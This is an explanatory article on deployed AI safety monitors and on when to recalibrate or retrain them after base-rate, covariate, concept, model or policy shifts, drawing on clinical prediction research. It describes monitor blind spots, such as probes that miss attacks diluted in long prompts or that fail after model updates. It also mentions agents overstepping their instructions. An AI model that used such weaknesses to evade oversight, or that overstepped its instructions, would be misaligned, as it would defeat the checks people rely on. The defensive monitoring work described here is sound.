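# When recalibrating a deployed AI monitor is enough and when it must be retrained

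## What a monitor's score means and what can change after deployment

An AI monitor is a classifier that runs beside a deployed AI system and scores each input, output or action for how likely it is to be harmful. Companies that offer large language models use monitors to refuse requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and to stop software agents before they delete or leak something. Developers train a monitor on labelled examples collected before launch. After launch, the users, the monitored model and the company's rules change, so a score that once meant a one-in-ten chance of harm may no longer mean that. The operator can then recalibrate the monitor, which means correcting how its scores translate into probabilities or decisions, or retrain it.

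### Kinds of monitor

A text classifier takes the words of a conversation as its input. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely copied example, built at Meta from a language model with seven billion parameters. Its input is a written policy (a numbered list of forbidden categories) followed by the conversation. Its output starts with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and the score is the probability that this word is "unsafe". To produce that word, the language model computes a raw number for every word that could come next. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the score as exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*)), where *u* is the raw number for "unsafe" and *s* is the raw number for "safe".

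A probe is a much smaller classifier. Its input is the guarded model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes internally for each token, or fragment of text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini models. The simplest design takes a weighted sum of each token's activations, averages these sums over all tokens, adds a constant and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Because the guarded model computes its activations anyway, running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model for the same job.

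The third option is to prompt a general-purpose language model to act as judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a judge for a coding agent. Before the agent runs a risky command, a separate model checks the user's request and the agent's planned action, then allows or blocks the command. Judges often return only a verdict, without a score. Kramár and colleagues did not need a threshold for theirs, so they had none to adjust.

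Real systems chain these parts together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Anthropic. Suppose a user asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 about storing an industrial chemical. A probe scores the exchange while the model is still writing its answer, and gives it 0.88. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), that is about 2.0. If this exceeds the probe's threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which reads the text and might return 0.05, or about −3.0 in log-odds. The system then combines the two scores as 0.55 × 2.0 + 0.45 × (−3.0) = −0.25, a probability of 0.44. With a final threshold of 0.5 the user gets the answer, and with a final threshold of 0.4 the user gets a refusal. The scores and final thresholds here are invented, but the system does use weights of 0.55 and 0.45. In a month-long trial on live traffic from December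 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or 50 in every 100,000 exchanges.

### Measuring a monitor

Suppose an operator has people label 10,000 recent cases and compares the labels with the monitor's decisions. The counts are made up:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
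| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 80 in 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 99 in 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 80 in 179, or 45%. Clinical papers call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value".

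Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, the false alarms in this table outnumber the correct alarms, because harmless cases are far more common than harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues accounted for that imbalance when they chose their threshold. They gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, and twenty-five times the weight of a false alarm on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks.

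The scarcity of real violations also makes a monitor's miss rate hard to estimate. Anthropic measured its judge's false-positive rate as 0.4% on 10,000 real actions, but had only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions on which to measure the miss rate. The judge missed 17% of them, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

All these figures describe a monitor at one threshold. Discrimination describes the scores themselves, and measures how reliably harmful cases score above harmless ones. The usual summary is AUC, the probability that a randomly drawn harmful case scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the scores match the actual frequency of harm. If a monitor is well calibrated, roughly one in ten of the cases it scores near 0.10 will be harmful.

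### Good ranking with bad probabilities, and the reverse

A monitor can have either property without the other. Halving every score keeps the cases in the same order, so AUC does not change, but every probability is now wrong. If all 10,000 cases in the table were instead given a score of 0.01, the average prediction would match the base rate exactly, but the scores could not be used to distinguish one case from another.

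In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tested EchoNext-Mini, which predicts heart disease from electrocardiograms, on 45,878 patients at a hospital in another city. For weak pumping function, the model ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.835, but its average predicted risk was 39.9% when only 16.0% of patients had the condition. Its combined score for any structural heart disease ranked patients less well, with an AUC of 0.790, but was far better calibrated (44.4% predicted, 47.2% observed). The move to a new hospital did not cause the inflated risks for weak pumping function, because the model also predicted 35.4% against a true 17.7% on test data from the original hospital. Poor calibration in a new setting therefore does not prove that the setting caused it.

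Miscalibration matters when a decision depends on the score's value. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on two million patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2 (AUC 0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, almost twice the 110 selected by QRISK2.

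Safety classifiers have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on twelve datasets and found that they tended to be overconfident. They measured this with expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps. On prompts written to evade safeguards, the classifier WildGuard had an F1 score (a blend of precision and recall) of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. The problem persists in newer classifiers. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard separates harmful from harmless text very well, but that its confidence is unreliable.

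How much a wrong probability matters depends on how the operator chose the threshold. If the rule is "refuse above 20%", a wrong probability can lead to a wrong decision. Many operators instead choose whatever threshold flags a fixed share of harmless traffic. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies probes with a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. With this kind of threshold, the score doesn't need to be a true probability, but harmless cases must keep scoring as they did when the operator set the threshold.

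Moving a threshold also requires scores that lie between the extremes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a monitor that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. A version that returned the label without reasoning had smooth, well-calibrated scores.

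### Five changes after deployment

The simplest change is in the base rate. Suppose the company in the table signs up many schools, and the share of harmful cases falls from 1% to 0.1%, while harmful and harmless requests each look the same as before. In 10,000 cases there are now 10 harmful ones, and the monitor still flags 8 of them. It also still flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 100. Recall and the false-positive rate are unchanged, but precision has dropped from 45% to 7%. The scores are now too high as well, because a case that should have scored 0.10 before should now score about 0.01. This is called label shift. It is familiar in medicine, where a university hospital may see more patients with a given disease than a regional one does.

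In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but any particular input is as harmful as before. For example, programmers who used to paste in a few lines might start pasting in whole codebases. When Kramár and colleagues tested this kind of shift, one of their probes, trained only on short prompts, missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of attacks placed in very long prompts. The miss rate at a fixed threshold doesn't by itself show whether long prompts merely score lower across the board or the probe no longer ranks attacks above harmless prompts, which would be a far worse fault.

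Concept shift is a change in the relation between features and harm, which can happen even when the inputs look the same. For example, if the name of a sweet becomes street slang for a drug, a message asking where to buy some carries a different risk than it did before. Van Calster and colleagues give a medical parallel in fertility treatment, where European clinics began to transfer fewer embryos at a time and freeze more for later. This change in practice can alter a couple's chance of success even when everything on their record is the same.

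The guarded model can also change. When a company replaces or fine-tunes it, a probe receives different activations for the same prompt. Shire and Kim left probes and thresholds untouched across 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUC never moved by more than 0.0058 in their main comparisons. The probe still ranked prompts about as well as before, but its threshold was now in the wrong place. Other updates can also worsen the ranking. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that a probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of tests after a common form of light fine-tuning, and in 1.9% after quantisation, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision.

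Duan notes that text classifiers are easier to reuse when the monitored model changes, because their input is ordinary text. However, a new model may phrase its answers differently, which can affect the classifier's scores. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard answers from ten different language models, its calibration error ranged from 10.5% to 49.4%.

The last change is to the policy itself. When a company adds or drops a rule against some kind of content, it immediately changes which cases count as harmful, even if the traffic stays the same. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to handle this by taking conversations that broke a rule, deleting that rule from the policy in the input, and changing the correct answer to "safe". An operator can therefore rewrite the policy without changing the weights, at least for rules close to the ones in training. The prompt for Anthropic's judge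 likewise has slots where users describe what to trust, block and exempt. A probe has no such slot, and the old policy is fixed in its weights.

These changes usually happen together. A new chatbot release can bring new activations, new users and a revised policy in the same week. Different changes can also produce the same symptom. For example, precision can fall because the base rate is lower, which leaves the monitor's ranking intact, or because the monitor no longer detects harm.

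### Why medicine met the problem first

Doctors have long used risk models in hospitals whose patients, equipment and treatment practices differ from those of the hospital where the model was built. When a model performed badly in a new hospital, researchers often built another. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, count around 60 models for breast cancer prognosis and more than 300 for cardiovascular risk, many with similar inputs. Building a new model discards the information gained from the earlier model's patients, and the local dataset is often too small to support a new model. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* argues on statistical grounds for updating the old model instead, because an update usually requires estimating fewer quantities and so gives more stable predictions. Medical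 researchers therefore developed a graded set of repairs, from adding a constant to the score to fitting a new model. *Learning from drops*, on blood tests for cancer, bases the size of the repair on the type and magnitude of the deterioration and the amount of new data.

Some of this should carry over to AI directly. Most clinical models are regressions, which compute a weighted sum of a patient's characteristics, and a linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations. The comparison is weaker for larger monitors, and Binuya and colleagues found no guidance on updating deep neural networks. They do report a view that applies to any score, which is that poor discrimination is worse than poor calibration because recalibration can fix poor calibration. An operator whose monitor has started to go wrong needs to know what evidence would justify a small repair to the score and what would rule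 it out.

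## The levels of repair, from an added constant to a new model

Every clinical repair keeps part of the old model and estimates the rest from new data. A clinical regression or a linear probe computes its log-odds, *Z*, as a constant plus a weighted sum of *p* inputs. The smallest repair adds one number to *Z*, while the largest re-estimates every weight and adds inputs that the old model lacked. *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) sets out the levels from a new intercept to refitting and gives the number of quantities to estimate at each. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* (Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues, 2017) adds extension, the level that includes new inputs.

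| Repair | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate | Counterpart in an AI monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | *Z* | 0 | Unchanged monitor |
| New intercept | *a* + *Z* | 1 | Moved threshold or new bias term |
| New intercept and slope | *a* + *bZ* | 2 | Platt scaling; temperature scaling (slope only) |
| Flexible recalibration | *f*(*Z*), a rising curve | Usually 3 or more | Isotonic regression or a spline on the score |
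| Refitting | New constant and new weights on the same inputs | *p* + 1 | Refitted probe or fine-tuned classifier |
| Extension | The same, plus *m* new inputs | *p* + *m* + 1 | Probe on another layer, or a new architecture |

### A new intercept

An operator finds the constant *a* by fitting a logistic regression to recent labelled cases, holding the weight of *Z* at 1 so that only *a* can vary. The fitted value makes the average predicted probability equal to the share of those cases that were harmful.

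Vergouwe and colleagues give an example from prostate cancer. Doctors had built a model on 409 hospital patients to predict whether a cancer was indolent, meaning unlikely to become dangerous. In the hospital group, 20% of the cancers were indolent. Of 278 cancers found by a Rotterdam screening programme, 49% were indolent, and the model's predictions for them were far too low. Adding 2.58 to every man's log-odds corrected the predictions without changing the weights on the model's seven inputs. A predicted chance of 20%, for example, became 77%.

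For a monitor that flags everything above a threshold, adding a constant to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that constant. After each model update in their first experiment, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold to flag 1% of them. In all nine comparisons, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, including the case where it had risen to 15.12%. In that case, the old threshold had caught 79% of harmful prompts after the update, but only because it was flagging so many prompts overall. The new threshold caught 35%, slightly fewer than the 40% caught before the update.

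Setting a threshold can take very few labels. The probe in *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reads a video-language model's activations and judges whether the model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On new data where the true answer was usually "not ready", the probe called 99.28% of cases ready. Refitting only the threshold, on eight labelled videos, corrected this, but accuracy was barely higher than if the probe had always answered "not ready". Where the base rate had shifted, even the best possible threshold beat that constant answer by at most 2.8 percentage points, and the probe's AUC was only 0.65 to 0.76.

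### Why a changed base rate calls for a constant

Bayes' rule shows when one constant is exactly the right repair. Let π be the base rate and *x* everything the monitor reads about a case. Then

odds of harm given *x* = [p(*x* | harmful) / p(*x* | harmless)] × [π / (1 − π)].

The first factor is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often harmful cases look like *x* with how often harmless ones do. The other factor is the odds of harm before the monitor has read anything. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

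*Z* = log likelihood ratio + log(π / (1 − π)).

Now let the base rate change while harmful cases, as a group, look the same as before, and so do harmless ones. The likelihood ratio of every case stays the same, so only the last term moves:

new *Z* = old *Z* + log(π_new / (1 − π_new)) − log(π_old / (1 − π_old)).

The correction does not contain *x*, so it is the same for every case.

Developers often train monitors on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, because harmful ones are rare in real traffic. Suppose such a monitor is deployed where 1% of cases are harmful. The old base rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and the new one has log-odds of log(1/99), or −4.60, so the correction adds −4.60 to the log-odds of each score. A score of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.20, which the correction lowers to −2.40, a probability of about 0.083.

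Counting cases gives the same answer. Among training cases that scored 0.90, nine were harmful for every harmless one. Because the two classes were equally common in training, a harmful case was nine times as likely as a harmless one to get this score. In deployment there are 99 harmless cases for every harmful one, so cases with this score include 9 harmful ones for every 99 harmless ones, and the chance of harm is 9 in 108, or 0.083. An old score of 0.50 now means a 1% chance of harm, and an old score of 0.99 means a 50% chance.

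The rule extends to monitors with several categories. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) multiplies each category's probability by its new base rate divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Another option is to keep the base rate out of the score. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) notes that systems that recognise speakers by voice are often trained to output likelihood ratios, because their developers usually do not know how common genuine matches will be. Whoever deploys the system then supplies the base rate.

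Correcting for the base rate does not remove errors already in the score. As *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, an error in log-odds stays the same size, although the resulting error in probability may grow or shrink. Suppose the score in the example was 0.5 too high in log-odds, so the monitor gave 0.94 instead of the correct 0.90. After the correction, it gives 0.13 instead of 0.083, which overstates the risk by more than half.

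The derivation also assumes that each class looks the same as before, as in the label shift described earlier. Concept shift has no such formula and, as *Shift Happens* (2021) notes, is generally hard to correct for. A change in the overall rate of harm does not show that this assumption holds. In the prostate example, the rise from 20% to 49% implies a constant of about 1.4, but the fitted constant was 2.58, so something else also differed between the two groups of men. In Vergouwe and colleagues' second example, a model of death after brain injury moved from clinical trials, where 24% of patients died, to a European survey, where 34% did. Bayes' rule implies a constant of about 0.5, but the fitted constant was −0.01. The model had already given the survey patients higher risks based on their recorded injuries, so adding 0.5 would have counted the extra deaths twice.

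An operator therefore does better to fit the constant on labelled cases than to calculate it from the old and new base rates, unless there is good reason to think that only the base rate changed. Without labels, the operator has to estimate the new base rate, which requires further assumptions. If the threshold is only meant to flag 1% of harmless traffic, the monitor needs no repair after a pure base-rate change.

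### A new slope

Adding a constant moves all scores by the same amount, while the slope *b* changes how far apart they are. In the brain-injury example the fitted slope was 1.25, so the old predictions were too moderate. Multiplying every weight by 1.25, with a small change to the intercept, turned a predicted risk of 10% into about 7% and one of 80% into about 87%. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, often because the original developers fitted their model too closely to a small dataset. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, on acute stroke, states that this repair assumes the inputs keep their importance relative to one another and only their overall strength has changed.

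In machine learning, the same two-number repair is called Platt scaling. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that fits only the slope. It divides the log-odds by a number *T*, so *b* = 1/*T*. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.10 becomes 0.25. A score of 0.50 stays the same, so temperature scaling changes no decisions in a monitor with a threshold of 0.5. It also can't correct for a changed base rate, which requires an added constant.

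Updates to a guarded model can change both the mean and the standard deviation of a monitor's scores. Shire and Kim tried to reproduce the false-positive rates after an update by adjusting the old scores of harmless prompts to have the new mean and standard deviation. This replaces each old score *Z* with *a* + *bZ*, where *b* is the new standard deviation divided by the old one. In 63 preregistered tests, the estimated rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate 90.5% of the time, compared with 73.0% when they adjusted only the mean. In the 22 tests where the real rate had clearly changed, the figures were 77% and 41%.

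The spread matters so much because a threshold for 1% false positives sits far in the tail of the scores for harmless prompts. If those scores follow a bell curve and their standard deviation grows by 30%, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3.7%, even if the average score does not change. Moving the threshold corrects the false-positive rate whether the average or the spread has changed. However, matching the mean and spread of a group of scores does not show that the prompts are still ranked in the same order.

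### A flexible curve

Sometimes a monitor is accurate at low scores and badly overconfident at high ones, and no straight line in log-odds fits both. A spline can fit both by joining smooth curve segments. A common kind with three joints requires estimating three numbers, including the constant. Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. It sorts cases by score and merges neighbouring groups whose harm rates are in the wrong order. Suppose three bands of equal size have harm rates of 2% at the lowest scores, 8% in the middle and 5% at the top. The method merges the middle and top bands and gives every case in them a risk of 6.5%.

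Both methods can fit noise in the data, especially at the high end of the scale, where a monitor may have only a few labelled cases. Isotonic regression also creates ties, so after the merger above, an operator can no longer place a threshold between the middle and top bands. A spline fitted in the ordinary way can bend downwards, which reverses the order of some scores.

### Why the ranking stays the same

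A strictly increasing map *f* always sends a higher score to a higher score, so it keeps the cases in the same order. For any threshold *t* on the old scores, the cases above *t* are exactly those whose new scores are above *f*(*t*), so the monitor can still flag the same cases, with the same recall and false-positive rate. Every useful threshold on the new scores also corresponds to one on the old scores, so the whole trade-off between recall and false positives is unchanged. AUC is unchanged too, because it depends only on the order.

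In Vergouwe and colleagues' clinical results, adding a new intercept, and then a new slope as well, left AUC at 0.75 for prostate cancer, 0.84 for brain injury and 0.76 for serious infections in children with fever. This fits the argument that an increasing map doesn't change how a model ranks cases. Likewise, if a monitor catches 35% of harmful prompts when it flags 1% of harmless ones, no increasing map will make it catch 40% while still flagging 1% of harmless ones.

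For a monitor that only flags or passes, changing the intercept and slope has the same effect as moving the threshold. If *b* is positive, the rule "flag if *a* + *bZ* is above τ" is the same as "flag if *Z* is above (τ − *a*)/*b*". For example, with *a* = −1 and *b* = 0.5, a corrected probability above 0.50 corresponds to an old score above 0.88, so the operator could have kept the old scores and set the threshold to 0.88.

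The argument assumes that each case has a single score. If a monitor divides its probability among several categories, recalibration can change the ranking of cases, as Van Calster and colleagues found for a model that distinguishes three outcomes of early pregnancy. Suppose a monitor gives one request probabilities of 0.25 for harmless, 0.50 for weapons and 0.25 for fraud, and gives another 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. The first request ranks higher for weapons. If fraud then becomes a tenth as common relative to the other two categories, the corrected probabilities for weapons are 0.65 and 0.73, so the second request ranks higher.

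### Decisions that need the slope

Many monitors feed decisions that use more than one threshold. For example, a cascade might pass cases that score below 0.05, send those between 0.05 and 0.50 to a human reviewer, and block the rest. If the correct slope is 0.5 and the intercept is right, the upper threshold is in the right place. But 19% of cases that score 0.05 are harmful, so the cascade passes many cases that a reviewer should see. Adding a single constant would move both thresholds by the same amount in log-odds, which would make the upper one wrong. The operator has to fit the slope too or set the two thresholds separately.

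Combining scores raises a similar problem. In the earlier example of Anthropic's two-part system, the combined probability was 0.44. If the probe were twice as confident as it should be, correcting it would shrink its log-odds from 2.0 to 1.0 and lower the combined probability to 0.31. With a final threshold of 0.4, the user would then get an answer instead of a refusal. Rescaling one part does change the ranking by combined score, because it changes how much that part counts.

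Weighing missed harms against false alarms also requires probabilities. If missing a harmful action is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Binuya and colleagues report that recent clinical guidance uses this approach to evaluate models through net benefit, which credits correct alarms and subtracts false ones according to their relative harm. An operator might set one threshold for an agent deleting a temporary file and a much lower one for deleting a customer database. A well-calibrated score can be used with every threshold, whereas tuning them by trial and error would require separate labelled cases for each.

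To estimate the volume of harm, an operator adds up the monitor's probabilities over all traffic. A correct constant is enough to get the total right if the traffic resembles the labelled sample, but the slope affects how that total is divided among customers. Suppose two customers send 10,000 requests each, and the monitor predicts 100 harmful requests from the first and 2,000 from the second, when the true figures are 300 and 1,800. The predicted total of 2,100 is right, but the first customer sends three times as many harmful requests as predicted.

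### Separate maps for separate groups

The ranking argument assumes that one map is applied to every case. An operator can instead fit a separate map for each language, range of input lengths or type of customer. Each map preserves the order within its own group, but cases from different groups can change order relative to each other.

A monitor trained mostly on English might give every Swahili request log-odds 2.5 lower than it should. If it scores a harmful English request at 1 and a harmless one at −1, it scores an equivalent Swahili pair at −1.5 and −3.5. It orders each pair correctly but scores the harmful Swahili request below the harmless English one. It therefore gets three of the four possible comparisons between a harmful and a harmless request right, which gives a pooled AUC of 0.75. Adding 2.5 to the Swahili scores raises the pooled AUC to 1, even though the only new information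 used is the language of each request.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) applies the idea to groups found by a clustering algorithm. A single threshold for all prompts fell at different points in different clusters' score distributions, and in one cluster it fell in the middle of the unsafe prompts' scores. The researchers used a small labelled sample to rescale the detector's scores rather than to train a new classifier.

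This kind of repair might help with the long prompts discussed earlier, where a probe missed 88% of attacks. A lower threshold for long prompts will recover many of these attacks if they still score above harmless long prompts, but it will mostly produce false alarms if the scores of the two groups are mixed together. Every group also needs its own labelled cases. Fitting an intercept and slope for each of ten languages means estimating 20 numbers, and a rare language may not have enough known violations to estimate even one.

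The classifier's own verdict can also define the groups. A monitor may be right about nearly everything it calls unsafe but wrong about many of the cases it calls safe with low confidence. Separate maps for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts can then rank low-confidence "safe" cases above low-confidence "unsafe" ones. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) uses the classifier's internal representations as well as its score to estimate which verdicts are wrong.

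### New weights

Recalibration fails when the monitor no longer measures what it was trained to detect. This can happen to a probe even if the guarded model still represents harm as clearly as before.

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. In the old model, harmful prompts cluster around (1, 0) and harmless ones around (−1, 0), so a probe with weights (1, 0) separates them by their first coordinate. An update then rotates all activations by 90 degrees, moving the harmful prompts to around (0, 1) and the harmless ones to around (0, −1). The probe now gives both groups scores near zero. No constant, slope or curve can separate them, because each adjusts only the score. A new probe with weights (0, 1) would separate them as well as the old one did before the update.

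A smaller rotation does less damage. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, calculates the damage when harmless and harmful activations form two round clouds with equal spread. If the direction from harmless to harmful turns by an angle θ away from the probe's weights, the distance between the two groups' probe scores, measured in standard deviations, is multiplied by cos θ. A probe with an AUC of 0.95 would drop to 0.92 after a rotation of 30 degrees, 0.79 after 60 and 0.50 after 90.

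Lee and Kondor (2026) show in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if a new model's activations are an invertible affine transformation of the old ones, every linear probe on the old model has a counterpart on the new model that gives every input exactly the same score. Such a transformation combines a rotation, stretch or shear that can be undone with a constant shift. Lee and Kondor also prove that, under standard technical conditions, two models with identical outputs have final-layer activations related by such a transformation. Real updates change a model's outputs, so the relation is at best approximate.

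Duan found evidence that fine-tuning often moves the signal without erasing it. In 42 tests, probes retrained on the updated model's activations recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUC that the frozen probes had lost. Retraining requires labelled prompts, but the first repair on Duan's list, realignment, does not. It runs unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix *A* that maps the new activations back to the old ones. For a linear probe with weights *w*, scoring the mapped activations is the same as scoring the new activations with weights *A*ᵀ*w*, so realignment gives the probe new weights.

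A measured rotation does not by itself mean a probe needs new weights. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC on the prompt set used for training changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the cosine of the rotation angle. Part of the movement was probably in directions the probes do not read. Changing the prompts harmed these probes more than changing the model did. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in the original set caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts in another set. AUC on the base models was also lower on that second set, at 0.67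 to 0.84.

Refitting means estimating many more numbers than recalibration does. One of Tsatsos's base models has activations of 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe on one layer has 4,097 quantities to estimate, against two for an intercept and slope. Fine-tuning a text classifier such as Llama Guard can change billions of weights. Penalising large weights or large changes during training helps, but refitting still needs much more information from the data. In the prostate example, refitting all the weights on 278 men left AUC at 0.75, and the new predictions were too extreme, with an estimated calibration slope of 0.86 for future patients. Refitting raised AUC by 0.01 in each of the other two clinical examples.

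There is a middle option between recalibrating and refitting the weights from scratch. Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004), in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, pulled the refitted weights towards their recalibrated values, so that a weight moved far only if the new data strongly supported the change. They still preferred smaller updates unless the new sample was relatively large. The same technique works for a probe if the usual penalty on the size of the new weights is replaced with a penalty on their distance from the old ones.

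### New inputs or a new structure

New weights can't help if the monitor's inputs lack the relevant information. Van Calster and colleagues' pregnancy model originally used two measurements of one hormone. Their extension added a second hormone, progesterone, and re-estimated all the weights. An AI monitor that receives only a user's latest message may need the earlier conversation, and one that reads an agent's commands may need the files those commands act on. A probe may need input from another layer of the model it monitors.

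Sometimes the information is present but the monitor's structure dilutes it. For example, a probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a short attack in a long prompt. If each of 50 tokens in an attack scores 10 and every other token scores −2, a prompt of 100 tokens averages 4, well above the −2 of a harmless prompt. A prompt of 10,000 tokens averages −1.94, and ordinary variation between prompts would hide the difference. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the attack would also flag a large share of harmless long prompts. A monitor that takes the highest average over any 100 consecutive tokens would still give the attack a 4. But it would need its own training and threshold, because a long harmless prompt contains thousands of such stretches and any of them might score high by chance.

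## What labelled cases reveal about the damage

To choose among these repairs, an operator needs an audit, a sample of recent cases that people or a trusted judge have labelled. For each case the audit records the monitor's score, the label, and facts such as the language and length of the prompt. Five measures computed from these records show whether recalibrating the scores is enough or whether the monitor no longer separates harmful cases from harmless ones.

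### Computing the measures

The calibration intercept is the constant *a* that the operator fits in the smallest repair, with the weight on the monitor's log-odds, *Z*, fixed at 1. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value means the scores are too high. An intercept of −0.7, for instance, means the monitor overstates the odds of harm by a factor of about two.

The calibration slope is the weight *b* from a second regression, which also estimates a constant. The ideal slope is 1. The constant usually differs from the calibration intercept because the slope is now free to vary. An operator who repairs the slope should use the slope and constant from this second regression together.

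To draw the calibration curve, the operator sorts the cases by score, divides them into groups, and plots each group's average score against the share of its cases that were harmful. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, urge researchers to look at this plot as well as the summary numbers, because a model can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong in one range of risk. If the points lie on a straight line in log-odds, a constant and a slope will correct the scores. If the curve bends but keeps rising, the operator needs a flexible map. If a group with higher scores has a lower harm rate than the group below it, and chance can't explain the difference, the monitor is ranking those cases wrongly.

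In an audit, AUC is the share of pairs of one harmful and one harmless case in which the harmful case scores higher. Ties count as half. But AUC covers all possible thresholds, including many that would flag far too much harmless traffic.

Recall at the permitted false-positive rate is closer to what an operator needs. Suppose the limit is 1% and the audit contains 9,900 harmless cases. The operator sorts them by score and sets the threshold at the 100th-highest score, so that 99 cases lie above it. The share of harmful cases above the same threshold is the best recall the monitor can achieve within the limit.

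This last measure shows whether recalibration can be enough. If no threshold on the new data reaches the required recall within the permitted false positives, no single recalibration of the scores will either, because it leaves the cases ranked in the same order.

All five measures are worth repeating for each subgroup. If a monitor catches 85% of 900 harmful requests in English and 20% of 100 harmful requests written as code, its overall recall is 78.5%, which hides the failure on code. A monitor can also fail the overall check even though every subgroup would pass with its own threshold, as in the earlier example of English and Swahili requests. In that case, a separate map for each subgroup can help where a single map cannot.

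### Three audits of one monitor

In this example, a monitor with a threshold of 0.10 caught 80% of harmful cases and flagged 1% of harmless ones at launch. Its operator requires a recall of at least 70% and a false positive rate of at most 1%. The operator then audits it at three customers, each with 1% harmful traffic. The numbers below are invented, assuming that the monitor's scores, in log-odds, follow one bell curve for harmful cases and another for harmless ones, and that the audits are large enough to make chance variation negligible.

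| | Launch | Bank | School | Software company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| False-positive rate at old threshold | 1.0% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Recall at old threshold | 80% | 90% | 76% | 31% |
| Best recall at 1% false positives | 80% | 80% | 80% | 23% |

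The bank's monitor needs only a constant correction. Its customers often talk about theft and fraud, and every score is 1.5 too high in log-odds. At the old threshold, the monitor has higher recall than at launch but raises three times as many false alarms. Subtracting 1.5 from each log-odds score, or raising the threshold from 0.10 to about 0.33, restores both rates to their launch levels.

The school's monitor needs a slope correction. Its average score matches the share of harmful cases, so the intercept is 0 and comparing averages would not reveal the fault. The calibration curve does reveal it, since 4.5% of the cases that score 0.01 are harmful, and only 82% of those that score 0.99. If the school only flags or passes requests, lowering the threshold to about 0.05 is enough. If it also clears every request below 0.01 without review, it needs the corrected log-odds, which are 0.5*Z*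 − 0.75.

The software company's monitor has the same intercept and slope as the school's, but it needs retraining because attacks hidden in code now score much closer to ordinary requests. Catching 70% of them would mean flagging about 14% of harmless requests, far above the limit. Rescaling would correct the probabilities, turning a score of 0.90 into 0.41, but the best recall at 1% false positives would still be 23%.

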